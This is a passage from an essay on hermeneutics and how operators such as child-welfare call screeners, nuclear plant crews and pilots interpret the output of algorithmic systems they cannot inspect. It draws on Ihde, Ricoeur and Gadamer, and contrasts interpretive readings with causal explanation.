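# Hermeneutics and the interpretation of algorithmic systems by the people who must act on them

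## Acting on an algorithm that someone else designed

Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation. It developed around texts whose meaning mattered and was in doubt, above all scripture, law and the Greek and Latin classics. Philosophers later extended it to actions, works of art and human existence in general. Some philosophers now apply it to software because pilots, radiologists, soldiers and caseworkers act on the output of algorithmic systems that they did not design and often cannot inspect, and someone has to work out what that output means in the case at hand. Here, an algorithmic system is the software together with the interface and organisation that deliver its output. An operator is anyone who must act on the output or supervise the system.

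In a hypothetical case, a teacher calls a child-protection hotline to report that a six-year-old has come to school hungry and in the same clothes all week. The caseworker screening the call enters the names of the people in the household, and a program returns a risk score of 17 out of 20. She has an hour to decide whether to send an investigator or close the report. A wrong decision either frightens a family that has done nothing wrong or may leave a child in danger.

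The caseworker is fictional, but her situation is realistic. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used such a tool since 2016, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes how they see its scores, which run from 1 to 20. When the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the application defaults to an investigation (supervisors can override the default, and regularly do). At 17, she sees the number and the software proposes nothing. The investigator who takes over the case never sees the score, so the screener and her supervisor have to decide what the 17 means. An hour is also more than some screeners take. In the Colorado county that *Sibyl* (2021) describes, teams of screeners, working at that point without a model, decided after a minute or two of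 discussion.

### What the caseworker may not know

A call screener in Allegheny County does not see the rule that turned a family's records into a score of 17. The tool's developers began with 800 features of administrative data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the tool's purpose as distilling such data into one number, because call workers could not use it systematically case by case. When researchers interviewed the county's screeners in 2022, they found that the screeners did not know which data entered the score or how much each item weighed. Some screeners reran the tool with slightly altered data to see what would change.

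A score also depends on data, both the family's own records and the past cases from which the model learned. The first Allegheny model was built from nearly 77,000 referrals made from 2010 to 2014. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a sharply critical account, reports that a family's earlier involvement with New York's child-welfare agency counts towards its score even if the agency found no abuse. A caseworker looking at such a score cannot tell whether it rests on an old report that led to no finding of abuse.

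The designers' purpose can be hard to determine. The first version of Allegheny's tool predicted whether someone would report the family again and whether a court would remove the child. The developers dropped the first prediction because it meant a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. According to the county's 2024 account, the score now gives the probability that a judge will order a removal within two years. The county's current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the same score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal and harm are different, since judges sometimes remove children who would have been safe at home, and many children come to harm without any judge hearing of it. A caseworker who takes the 17 as a measure of harm is following the county's own words, but she may still be wrong about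 what the model predicts.

Even if she knew all of that, she would still have to decide what the score means for this family. She cannot learn from a prediction based on past cases whether this child is hungry because nobody feeds him or because his father lost his job in March. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and attended to very high and very low ones. When their own decision differed from the score, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on history and its lack of contextual knowledge.

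Last, she may not know when the tool fails. During its first year in Allegheny, a software glitch produced some incorrect scores that looked the same as correct ones.

A person can have one of these gaps and not another. A statistician could know every weight in the rule and have no idea what a score of 17 means for a family she has never heard of. An experienced hotline worker who knows nothing of the rule could have noticed, over some years, that the tool scores households with long files too high. Saying that the caseworker "doesn't understand the algorithm" is therefore of little use unless one specifies which gap one means.

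### Opacity

When a person cannot know the steps or reasons that lead from a system's input to its output, the system is usually called opaque to that person. The best-known philosophical definition of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys's 2009 work on computer simulations in science, and *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) examines it closely. For Humphreys, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at t. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all the epistemically relevant elements.

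On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a moment. The same tool can be opaque to the caseworker and transparent to its developer, and less opaque to the caseworker after a week of training. But Beisbart points out that the definition leaves open which elements are relevant and what it takes to know one. If one divides the process coarsely (records go in, a prediction comes out), there are few elements and the caseworker already knows them. If one divides it into single additions and multiplications, nobody could go through them all, but it is doubtful that any one of them matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This fits the hotline better in one respect, since the caseworker's question is "why 17?" and the answer comes in degrees. But Beisbart's proposal concerns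 people in general, while the decision at the hotline falls to a caseworker with particular training and an hour to make it.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in machine learning in 2016, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out. One is secrecy. Defector reports that New York's yearly disclosures leave out detailed information about the data behind the city's models. An investigation by the news outlet The Markup was needed to reveal that the original model uses 279 variables. Secrecy also surrounds COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if the firm gave access. Another source is lack of technical skill, when the code is available but the person looking at it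 cannot read it.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and working of learned models. A procedure, rather than a programmer, sets how much each factor counts by adjusting weights until the predictions fit past cases. Burrell sees a mismatch between optimisation over a great many dimensions at once and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Disclosure and training people do little to reduce this mismatch. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes how a neural network predicts from how it came to predict that way, and argues that even full access to the learning mechanism does not explain the latter. Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) illustrates with the quantities a network constructs internally, which may not correspond to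 anything with a clear meaning for an expert in the field.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe a case that falls between those in the last two sources. People are competent to understand a model but still cannot, because it has too many connections to go through or because the developers retrain it every few weeks, before anyone can finish reviewing it. Wood and Rebera call such a system "opaque in practice" and keep "opaque in principle" for one that no human, developer or user, is in a position to understand. The distinction makes no difference to a caseworker who has an hour, but it matters a good deal to the county that employs her, which has months and could hire a statistician.

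### Programs that no one understands

Even before machine learning, there were programs that nobody fully understood, as an essay in the magazine Eurozine shows. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a whole chapter to "incomprehensible programs", by which he meant software that people had written by hand. Teams put these systems together over many years. By the time an organisation starts to use one, most of the original programmers have left or moved on to something else, and no person or small group can any longer grasp its inner workings. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had made a related point in 1967 against the comforting idea that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do: "There isn't any one programmer." A program does not have to be very large to be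 hard to understand. Weizenbaum's example in the 1980s was Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code, which is small by present standards.

Weizenbaum concluded that nobody can know the criteria behind such a system's decisions, and that these criteria become immune to change, because anyone who alters a program without understanding it risks breaking it permanently.

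The Allegheny tool supports part of this. A team led from Auckland University of Technology, with members from three other universities, developed the model using data from the county. County leaders, with input from frontline staff, have since revised the policies that attach consequences to a score. No single designer can therefore tell a caseworker what a score of 17 was meant to convey. But Weizenbaum's stronger claims do not hold there. The county can state what the model predicts, and the developers changed that target between versions without breaking the tool. A system's main criteria can thus be known and open to revision even when no one person fully understands the system.

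In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, raised a different worry, perhaps the one that matters most to an operator. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine, but thought they might do so too slowly and criticize it only long after it had done its work. An explanation of the 17 that takes a statistician three weeks to produce can't help the caseworker this afternoon.

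### Interpretation, from texts to people

Hermeneutics also began with authors whom no reader could question. Friedrich Schleiermacher, a theologian in early nineteenth-century Berlin, thought the interpreter's task was to reconstruct what an author meant, using both the language the author shared with the first readers and the author's own life and habits of thought. The aim was to understand the author as well as, and eventually better than, the author did. Minsky's remark poses a problem for applying this approach to the 17, because the score has several authors and none of them had this family in mind.

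Much of the present dispute rests on a distinction Wilhelm Dilthey drew later in the century between explaining nature and understanding human expression. For Dilthey, a physicist explains a falling stone by bringing it under causal laws, whereas we understand a letter, a law or a raised hand in a classroom as an expression of somebody's life and purposes. A risk score does not fit neatly into either category. Its weights came from a calculation, which we can explain. But the county chose to predict removals and to treat a score of 18 differently from a 17, and we understand those choices by asking what people were trying to achieve.

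Martin Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), and his student Hans-Georg Gadamer, in *Truth and Method* (1960), turned attention from the author to the interpreter. Every reader brings expectations about what sort of thing a text is and what it is likely to be about, and could not start interpreting it without them. These expectations are called pre-understanding. Gadamer also called them prejudices, in the old sense of judgments made before all the evidence is in, and held that they can be sound or unsound.

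A reader might test her expectations through the hermeneutic circle, in which she uses her understanding of the whole to interpret the parts and revises that understanding as she reads them. Suppose the teacher's report contains the sentence "Mother left the children with her sister again." "Left" can mean abandoned or dropped off, and "again" can be a reproach or a plain note of routine. The caseworker expects hotline reports to be about neglect, so she concludes that the mother has abandoned her children and makes a habit of it. Two lines down she learns that the mother works nights and that the aunt lives next door, and she now reads "again" as a description of routine childcare. The report starts to look like one about a poor household that copes, so she goes back to the hunger and the unwashed clothes and weighs them differently. Her expectation about hotline reports misled her at first,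 but without it she would have had no interpretation for the later lines to correct.

The score becomes part of the same process of interpretation. If the caseworker sees the 17 before she opens the report, she could well be more inclined to read the word "again" as a reproach. The report can also change her reading of the 17. A reading here is an operator's interpretation of what the system is doing and what its output means in the case at hand.

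The usual reply to the charge of circular reasoning is that an expectation is a provisional guess, which the text can overturn. The political theorist Judith Shklar raised a more serious objection in 1986. She argued that the hermeneutic circle makes sense only where the parts belong to a known and closed whole, and that perhaps only the Bible, for a believer, meets that condition. She added that in social science interpretation is no substitute for explanation. Both points apply more strongly to a risk score than to a sentence. Readers can use the surrounding text to correct a bad reading of a sentence, but a bare number comes with almost no context. Philosophers who follow Don Ihde in extending interpretation to instruments, or Paul Ricoeur in extending it to actions, need to explain what could take the place of that context.

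### Control and knowledge

Suppose the caseworker closes the report and the child comes to serious harm. On the classical view, whether anyone may blame her depends on two conditions. The control condition requires that the action was up to her, and the knowledge condition requires that she was aware of what she was doing, including its likely consequences. Both go back to Aristotle, who held that people do not act voluntarily when they act under force or through ignorance.

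The control condition seems fairly well met at the hotline, because the county leaves the decision to the screener and her supervisor, although some screeners told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the tool. The tool's opacity threatens the knowledge condition. A nurse who injects the contents of a mislabelled syringe fully controls the movement of her hand but does not know what she is giving the patient, and we excuse her unless she ought to have checked. A caseworker who relies on a score of 17 without knowing what it measures or when it goes wrong is in some respects like the nurse, because she knows that she is making a decision but not how good a reason the score is for it.

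Unlike the nurse, who thinks she knows what is in the syringe, the caseworker knows that she does not know what is in the score, and ignorance is a weaker excuse when a person is aware of it. Wood and Rebera note that using an opaque system may count as negligent if its unpredictability is likely to lead to dangerous outcomes that the user can foresee. But to call the caseworker negligent is to assume that she could have done something better. She cannot inspect the model, and ignoring the score has risks too. According to Allegheny County's figures, before the tool was introduced, screeners turned away one in four of the highest-risk referrals and sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk ones. (The county presumably sorted those referrals by the model's own scores, so the comparison favours the tool.) If her ignorance excuses her, and the designers and the county have excuses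 too, there may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for the harm.

People disagree about cases like hers on two questions. The first is what kind of understanding she needs before she acts on the score of 17. She might need a sound interpretation of what it means in this case, knowledge of what produced it, or only good evidence that similar scores have usually been right. The second is what the child's family, or the county, can hold her responsible for if she acts without that understanding.

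## The hermeneutic view: what a machine does can be read

People who hold the hermeneutic view would tell the caseworker that she needs a sound reading of the 17 and can reach one without seeing inside the model. They draw mainly on Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, and Paul Ricoeur, a French philosopher. Ihde described how people learn about the world from an instrument's display. Ricoeur argued that we can interpret what people do much as we interpret what they write. Neither had risk scores in mind, so it takes some work to see how much of either argument applies to them.

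### Reading a device to know the world

Ihde sorted the relations between people and devices by where a person's attention goes. In an embodiment relation, the person perceives the world through the device. Someone wearing glasses looks at the street, not at the lenses, and a blind man with a cane feels the kerb at its tip rather than the handle in his palm. In a hermeneutic relation, the person looks at the device and reads it to learn about something else. A woman who checks the thermometer outside her kitchen window knows that it is freezing, though she feels warm and sees only a column of liquid next to a scale.

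Ihde wrote the embodiment relation as "(I – technology) → world" and the hermeneutic relation as "I → (technology – world)". The brackets mark what the person treats as a unit. The man treats the cane as part of his arm, while the woman treats the thermometer and the cold as one thing. She more or less has to, because she can't check the link between them from her kitchen. Ihde called that link the enigma position. If the thermometer has stuck, she will be wrong about the weather however well she reads the scale.

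(He also described an alterity relation, in which a person deals with a device as though it were someone else, as many people now do with chatbots, and a background relation, such as the one we have with a heating system until it stops.)

Ihde's larger aim with this scheme, as Würtenberger explains in *Communicating with Technical and Scientific Artifacts between Hermeneutics and Sociology of Science* (2024), was to close the gap that Dilthey had opened between explaining nature and understanding human expression. He hoped to do this by extending hermeneutics from texts to instruments and other material things. Some of his examples came from archaeology, where scientific work on artefacts has refuted claims in historical texts.

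Operators mostly relate to algorithmic systems hermeneutically, by reading their output to learn about something else. A caseworker reads a risk score to learn about a family, and the supervisor of an AI agent reads its log to find out what happened to her files. With practice, people do this so quickly that they stop noticing they are reading, which makes it easy to forget the link between the display and the world.

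### The lamp at Three Mile Island

An accident at a nuclear power station shows how much can depend on that link. On 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, pressure rose in a reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open. A lamp on the control panel indicated that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the accident found later that year that the lamp "showed only that the signal had been sent". The valve stayed open for two hours and twenty-two minutes. In the first hundred minutes the cooling system lost some 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of its capacity, and part of the reactor core eventually melted.

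The operators read the lamp correctly but wrongly concluded that the valve was shut. The lamp worked, but it was wired to the valve's power supply rather than to the valve itself, so it showed only whether the power was on. When the valve moved as commanded, it was shut whenever the power was off, so the operators had little reason to distinguish the two.

The lamp was only one item on a very large panel. According to BTW Media, an online outlet, other instruments pointed to a continuing leak: the pipe that drained the valve was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the containment building, its sump was filling up, and the coolant pressure was falling. The crew already had an explanation for the hot pipe, because a small leak had been warming it for some time before the accident. They also saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank on which the valve sits. They had been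 trained never to let this tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which were replacing the water that the reactor was losing. Because steam and water were mixed in the system, the level in the tank no longer indicated how much water surrounded the core.

The panel was also hard to read on an ordinary day. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, so a lit alarm must have meant very little. Operators testified that a maintenance tag covered the indicator light for one of the emergency feedwater valves.

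No instrument displayed how much water was left, so somebody had to interpret conflicting signs. An engineer could reply that a position sensor on the valve would have made this unnecessary. Both points seem right. A better lamp would have prevented this misreading, but designers can't anticipate everything an operator will need to know, and she would still have to read the better lamp along with the rest of the panel.

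### Ricoeur on action as a text

The operators at Three Mile Island were reading instruments, but an algorithmic system often also acts, for example by proposing an investigation or deleting a file. In his 1971 essay *The Model of the Text*, Ricoeur described four changes that speech undergoes when someone writes it down. He argued that human action undergoes all four, so we can interpret a deed as we interpret a document. It is less clear whether an algorithm's output undergoes them too, and the answer differs from one change to the next.

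Ricoeur begins with fixation, by which writing preserves what someone said after she stops speaking. It does not preserve the event of her saying it, including her tone and expression. Actions can also leave something fixed behind. A signature, for example, still binds a firm long after everyone has forgotten the signing. An algorithm's output is easily fixed in this sense, since a county can store a score of 17 indefinitely. But unless somebody also keeps the version of the model and the family's records as they stood at the time, a later reader will have the number without the conditions that produced it.

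The next point of comparison is detachment from the agent. A published text can come to mean things its author never had in mind, and a deed has consequences that the person who did it never intended. The output is also detached from anyone's intention, but it did not become detached the way a text does, because no one meant "17" about this family in the first place.

Ricoeur's next trait is importance beyond the first situation. The trial of Socrates was finished in a day, but people still find meaning in it. A single risk score mostly lacks this trait, because it concerns one family on one afternoon and may change when the records do. A pattern of scores has more of it. New York's practice of counting past contact with the agency against a family matters well beyond any one household, and a judge or a journalist could reasonably ask what it means. So the system's conduct over many cases,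 together with the policies around it, is a better candidate for a "text" in Ricoeur's sense. Unfortunately, a caseworker with one score and an hour generally can't read that text as an auditor can.

The remaining trait is openness to new readers. Anyone who can read may take up a book, whereas a letter is addressed to someone in particular. Ricoeur thought that the meaning of an action likewise stays unsettled while new people go on judging it. At Three Mile Island, according to some of the testimony, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suggested closing the backup valve. He saw the same panel as the others but hadn't spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut. An algorithm's output is open to new readers only if the organisation lets them see it, and Allegheny's investigators never see it.

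### Explanation as a stage within understanding

Ricoeur rejected Dilthey's division between explaining and understanding. He thought a reader needs both, in a certain order. She first guesses what the whole text is about. There are no rules for making good guesses, but there are ways of testing them. Ricoeur compared these to courtroom arguments, where one side can show that its account is more probable than the other's without strictly proving it. In the explanatory stage, the reader takes the text apart and studies how its elements fit together, leaving aside for the moment what it means to her. She then returns to the text with a reading that her first guess could not have given her. Ricoeur pictured this process as an arc, with explanation in the middle.

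The Allegheny screeners who rerun the tool already do something similar. They start from a hunch about a score, test it, and go back to the family. A statistician's list of the entries that contributed most to the score of 17 would serve the same purpose better.

The argument for putting explanation in the middle is that the caseworker has to interpret both before and after it. With hundreds of features in the data, she needs a question to decide which of their effects are worth looking into, and once she has an answer, she still has to judge what follows for the child. This seems right about the caseworker, but it is less clear that Ricoeur's account extends to her case. The explanations he had in mind came from structural linguistics and the analysis of myths, where a scholar shows how the parts of a story relate to one another. An account of how weights and records cause a number is different,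 and closer to what Dilthey thought physicists do. Someone who prefers mechanistic explanations could also call the reader's guess a hypothesis, which would make interpretation a stage within explanation.

### A procedure for reading

Gadamer supplies two elements that a working procedure needs, application and the question. He held that applying a text is part of understanding it, not a later step. His model was the judge, who works out what a statute means partly by deciding what it requires in the case in front of her. As Würtenberger describes Gadamer's view of the question, a reader approaches a text with a question that guides her search but leaves room for an unexpected answer, and she can ask it only if she knows that there is something she doesn't know. Nesterov and Demina (2021), in *Technology and Understanding*, attribute to him a sequence that begins earlier, with surprise. A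 person meets something that matches nothing in her experience, asks herself a question about it, loosens her habitual rules for using words, and ends up with a changed way of speaking that fits what surprised her.

Together with the hermeneutic circle, this gives an operator something she could do. Suppose the caseworker has read about the mother who works nights and the aunt next door but has not yet looked at the score.

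1. She commits herself to an expectation. The family seems to cope, so she would guess a score of about 8.
2. She looks, and takes note of the surprise instead of explaining it away. The score is 17.
3. She turns the surprise into a question: what would have to be in the records for the number to be this high?
4. She revises her reading of the part and of the whole. Going back over her entries, she sees that she listed the aunt as a member of the household. She reruns the tool without the aunt and gets a 9. She now takes the 17 to reflect the aunt's history more than the mother's. She has also learned something about the tool, which counts whoever she types in.
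5. She applies the revised reading to the case. She could discard the 17 as the result of a typing mistake. But the aunt looks after these children every night, so her history may well matter, whatever the form says about households. The caseworker looks up what that history is.

The figures are invented, and a real score would seldom be so easy to break down. But in the example, the caseworker learns more about what to do next without learning any of the model's weights. She has a specific thing to look up, which she did not get from the 17 or the report.

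Most of this depends on her being surprised. If she sees the 17 before forming her own view, nothing will seem odd to her. At Three Mile Island the crew saw a hot pipe and a water level that rose while the pressure fell, but they explained each surprise separately and didn't ask what single condition would account for them all. In this way a person can go round the hermeneutic circle for two hours, fitting every new part into the same mistaken whole.

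### The circle and the thermostat

Mirzaei (2024), in *The Affinity between Feedback Mechanism and Hermeneutical Circle*, argues that this procedure has the same abstract form as feedback, which Norbert Wiener defined as controlling a system by putting the results of its past performance back into it. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. According to Mirzaei, causes and effects run in a loop in both the interpretive procedure and feedback. Both start from an error and correct it, and both can settle for a while without ever reaching a final resting point.

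Mirzaei also draws on history. Feedback devices go back at least to a Greek water clock of the third century BC, in which a float closed the inlet when the water stood too high. The idea became common among engineers only around 1800, when the spinning governor on James Watt's steam engine made it visible to everyone. Soon afterward, in lectures of 1809, the philologist August Boeckh spoke of a "hermeneutic circle". Mirzaei acknowledges that the timing may be a coincidence and that circular images turn up in many ancient cultures, and he leaves open whether either idea influenced the other, so the historical half of his argument is suggestive at best.

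The conceptual half is more useful, because engineers are strict about what makes a feedback loop work. Mirzaei reports the criteria of Otto Mayr, a historian of technology, for whom feedback requires a command, a variable it is meant to control, and a sensor that detects that variable. The lamp at Three Mile Island fails the last criterion, because it showed the operators the command, which they mistook for the state of the valve. The same test applies to any reading. A caseworker who checks her reading of the score against the county's description of the tool is comparing one statement with another. To close the loop, she needs evidence about the family itself that could prove her reading wrong.

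Mayr refused to count a loop as feedback if it ran through a human being. His example was the south-pointing chariot of ancient China, on which a geared pointer kept its direction while the driver steered by it. Mirzaei thinks this is too strict. The argument here depends on Mirzaei being right, because an operator who acts on a system's output is in the same position as the driver.

The comparison fails in one respect, because whoever sets a thermostat also decides what counts as an error, while a reader has to work that out as she reads. Mirzaei allows for this by distinguishing "conservative" feedback, which has a fixed goal, from "progressive" feedback, in which the goals can change, as when a cat chases a mouse. Calling both kinds feedback may hide the hardest part of reading, which is working out what counts as an error.

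### Technical works as works

Nordmann and Bylieva (2025), in *Hermeneutic Dimensions of Science and Technology*, propose treating technical works on a par with works of art. They think technology is as open to interpretation as art, although they concede that scientists do their best to make interpretation unnecessary. On their account, a novel, a painting, a clockwork, a factory or a social network is a small world with its own order, and an interpreter has to find their way around in it. An archaeologist who digs up a bronze axe works out the way of life in which it made sense, and someone who contemplates a machine can likewise work out the way of life of the people who are supposed to live with it.

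Nordmann and Bylieva hold that things have significance only within a working order, and that understanding such an order takes more than a list of facts about it. They borrow a phrase from the biography of the biologist Barbara McClintock, who had "a feeling for the organism", and say that many engineers have a feeling for the mechanism, which comes from taking part in its workings. An experienced hotline worker who knows how the tool usually behaves, but not the rule it follows, has this kind of feeling.

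They also include more than code and screens in the "text" of a digital technology. They count users' workarounds, support forums, public criticism, records of failures and even deliberate misuse, because developers respond to all of these with updates. On this view, a caseworker who wants to interpret the score should ask her colleagues what they do when they distrust it.

The analogy with art has an obvious limit. Nordmann and Bylieva say that a work never becomes entirely familiar, and that someone who engages with it properly comes away slightly changed. That is a good reason to return to a play, but the caseworker has to decide by four o'clock and needs one reading that is good enough to act on.

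The maxim that to understand something is to be able to do it, which Nesterov and Demina trace to the seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne, partly meets this need. By this definition, failing to understand means knowing that one cannot reach one's goal. The maxim gives a way to check whether an operator understands a tool. She does if she can predict when it will mislead her and act accordingly, regardless of what she knows about its weights. But the maxim is not specific to the hermeneutic view. A screener who mechanically followed every score from a very accurate tool could also do her job, and it would be strange to say that she had interpreted anything.

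### Whether the machine interprets too

Alberto Romele argues in *Digital Hermeneutics* (2020) that digital machines do some of the interpreting themselves. He thinks the interplay of databases and algorithms has something in common with human imagination, which also sorts scattered material into recognisable patterns. He also insists that a person's digital traces are never identical to the person, and worries that digital systems keep giving us an oversimplified picture of ourselves.

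Nordmann and Bylieva describe a related line of work in the philosophy of science, by Margaret Morrison, Mary Morgan and Nancy Cartwright, that treats the model as the interpreter. Scientists adjust the model until theory and data fit each other, and only then know what the data mean in light of the theory. This process changes the model rather than the reader, who changes when interpreting literature. Training a risk model looks rather like this.

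If Romele is right, the 17 is already an interpretation of the family, and the caseworker is interpreting that interpretation. This is a useful warning against reading the number as people usually read a thermometer, without thinking of it as an interpretation. The caseworker would do better to read it as she would a biography, knowing that a biography gives one writer's view of its subject. It doesn't follow that she can argue with the model as she might with a biographer, or defer to it as she might to a colleague.

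Razeghi (2026) goes further and reserves understanding for accountable humans. On this view, it is the caseworker who understands the case or fails to, whatever the machine does with the family's records. This keeps people from treating the score as a second opinion. As a definition of understanding, however, it seems to confuse understanding with accountability. A retired statistician who saw the file could interpret the 17 perfectly well without owing anyone an account of it. The caseworker's accountability for her decision is a reason to demand that she understand the score, but it is hard to see how it could also be part of what understanding is.

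### Objections

The most common objection is that an algorithm has no author whose meaning an interpreter could recover. Gadamer's followers can answer with his view that, as Würtenberger puts it, the meaning of a text does not come from the author's original intention, and writing exists independently of both its author and the people it was first addressed to. Judges interpret statutes that hundreds of legislators passed for different reasons, many without reading them.

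This is a good answer for statutes, whose words somebody chose in a language that the judge also speaks, but no one chose the weights in a learned model. A distinction that the philosopher H. P. Grice drew in 1957 helps to show how much of the objection remains. Spots on a child's face mean measles, although nobody means anything by them, and if the child turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. When a bus conductor rings the bell three times to mean that the bus is full, the rings mean that even if he has miscounted.

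The score of 17 has both kinds of meaning. The county's choices about what to predict and where to set its thresholds are like the bell, since people meant something by them. This family's getting a 17 is more like the spots. To know what it means, the caseworker needs to know something about what produces such scores, which she can't learn from anyone's purposes. The lamp at Three Mile Island also had both kinds of meaning. Its makers meant it to indicate that the valve was shut, but its state was a sign only that the power was off. The objection from the missing author is therefore about half right, because part of what an output means was not meant by anyone, and that part matters most when a system fails.

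A related complaint is that an algorithm cannot answer back. Gadamer modelled understanding on conversation, in which the other person can say "that isn't what I meant" or point out that one has asked the wrong question. He knew that books can't do this either. On his account, the interpreter puts the text's side of the conversation into words herself, so that, in Würtenberger's summary, two partners can communicate even though only one of them speaks. Würtenberger looks for a stronger reply to the complaint in the work of the sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that "articulation" is not confined to language and that instruments and trials take part in it. This means that one can question a thing by testing it, as the caseworker did when she removed the aunt and reran the tool.

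A test of this kind gives an answer that the person asking can't make up, but it answers only the question she asked. The tool returned a 9 without the aunt, but it could not have pointed out, as a colleague could have, that the aunt was the wrong person to worry about. Systems that produce fluent text do not remove this limitation, even though one can ask them questions. Nordmann and Bylieva report on a dialogue about hermeneutics that the philosopher Olga Stoliarova held with an AI system. She asked it for new concepts and got answers that looked thoughtful and original at first but, on inspection, summarised familiar approaches. She still found the exchange worth having because it prompted questions. An operator who asks an AI agent why it deleted a file also gets another output to interpret, but she needs the answer to be true.

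A remaining worry is that readers find in a machine what they have put there themselves. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this happen in the 1960s with his program ELIZA. It mostly turned people's sentences back into questions, yet some of them confided their troubles to it. According to hermeneutics, nobody can read without expectations, so it might seem to offer no grounds for objecting to such readings.

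Hermeneutics offers grounds for objecting to a reader's expectations, but they are weaker than one would like. Gadamer accepted that expectations can be unsound, and *What is the hermeneutical circle* points out that he could hardly do otherwise in a book with "truth" in its title. His best-known suggestion for identifying the sound ones was to rely on distance in time, because after some generations readers can see which of their predecessors' assumptions helped them understand a work and which got in the way. This may be good advice for critics of Homer, and an organisation that reviews its decisions every year could make some use of it, but it doesn't help someone who must act within an hour.

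Ricoeur's account of testing guesses suits her better, since she can weigh one reading against another the same afternoon. But such a test needs evidence that can count against a reading, and some operators have much more of it than others. The crew at Three Mile Island had a gauge showing falling pressure and, eventually, a colleague who took it seriously. A caseworker who closes a report may hear nothing more about the family, so if she has misread the score, she can go on misreading similar scores for years.

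## The explanatory view: a machine has causes, and readings must be tested against them

On the explanatory view, the caseworker can check her reading against what caused the 17, as well as against news of the family. Her reading is a guess about that cause, and it is right or wrong whether or not she ever hears of the family again.

The view belongs on the scientists' side of Dilthey's division. Nordmann and Bylieva, who want to extend hermeneutics to machines, begin by conceding an "original antagonism" between hermeneutics and science. Scriptures and poems need exegesis, which means patiently working out what a text means. Science, on this account, succeeds to the extent that it removes that need. Scientists interpret their data, but they seldom ask each other what a word in a paper means. When they no longer share a language, as in the chemical revolution of the eighteenth century, research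 breaks down.

Sometimes scientists remove it by agreeing on words that commit nobody to anything. Eighteenth-century physicists could not settle whether electricity was two opposed fluids or too much and too little of a single one. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg proposed writing E+ and E−, which suited both camps, and after that it mattered less and less what anyone privately took the symbols to mean. At other times an experiment does the work. When Heinrich Hertz took up Maxwell's equations, there were several interpretations of them and no physical test to choose between them. He then discovered radio waves, and he thought the most important result of those experiments was that they had specified what the equations meant physically. (He noted with some regret that people went on to offer rival interpretations of his discovery.)

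Nordmann and Bylieva think that the antagonism persists in science but not in technology. On the explanatory view, it persists in technology too. The operators at Three Mile Island could have argued for hours about what the lamp meant, but an electrician with a wiring diagram could have told them.

### A captain's wrong diagnosis

A mistake in a flight simulator shows how a reading can be wrong about causes. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) takes the example from a NASA study in which twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions. A captain cleared to climb to 5,000 feet set that altitude on the autopilot. This armed a function called altitude capture, so the aircraft was due to level off at 5,000 feet. Passing 4,000 feet, he changed the way the autopilot controlled the climb, and about three seconds later he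 turned a wheel to climb faster. The aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the button that holds the current altitude, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The capture function had in fact armed. Just before he turned the wheel, the aircraft had come close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to start levelling off, which automatically disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, turning the wheel put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, now with no upper limit. The only warning that the wheel could now have this effect was that one small window on the display went blank.

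The captain's reading accounted for what he had noticed, which is about all a critic could ask of a reading of a poem. But it was false. A captain who believes that the function failed to arm will check next time that it is armed, find that it is, and can still fly through his altitude.

Rushby calls an event like this an automation surprise, in which a system behaves differently than its operator's mental model predicts. A mental model is the operator's working picture of how the system behaves. Many surprises come from mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in. In this case, the captain assumed he was adjusting a climb with a limit.

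The explanatory view generalises from cases like his. The autopilot's current state and the control that the pilot moves determine its next state, so there is a fact about why the aircraft kept climbing. Likewise, the weights of a learned risk model determine the score for a given set of records, and the weights of a language model determine how probable each next word is. A reading that conflicts with such a fact is wrong, even if it agrees with everything else on the panel.

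### Comparing an autopilot with its manual

Designers can look for surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) worked out how to do this for a modern airliner's autopilot, whose behaviour they had mapped in extensive simulator flights. They described the machine as a set of states and the moves between them, described the pilot's model of the machine in the same form, and ran the two models in parallel.

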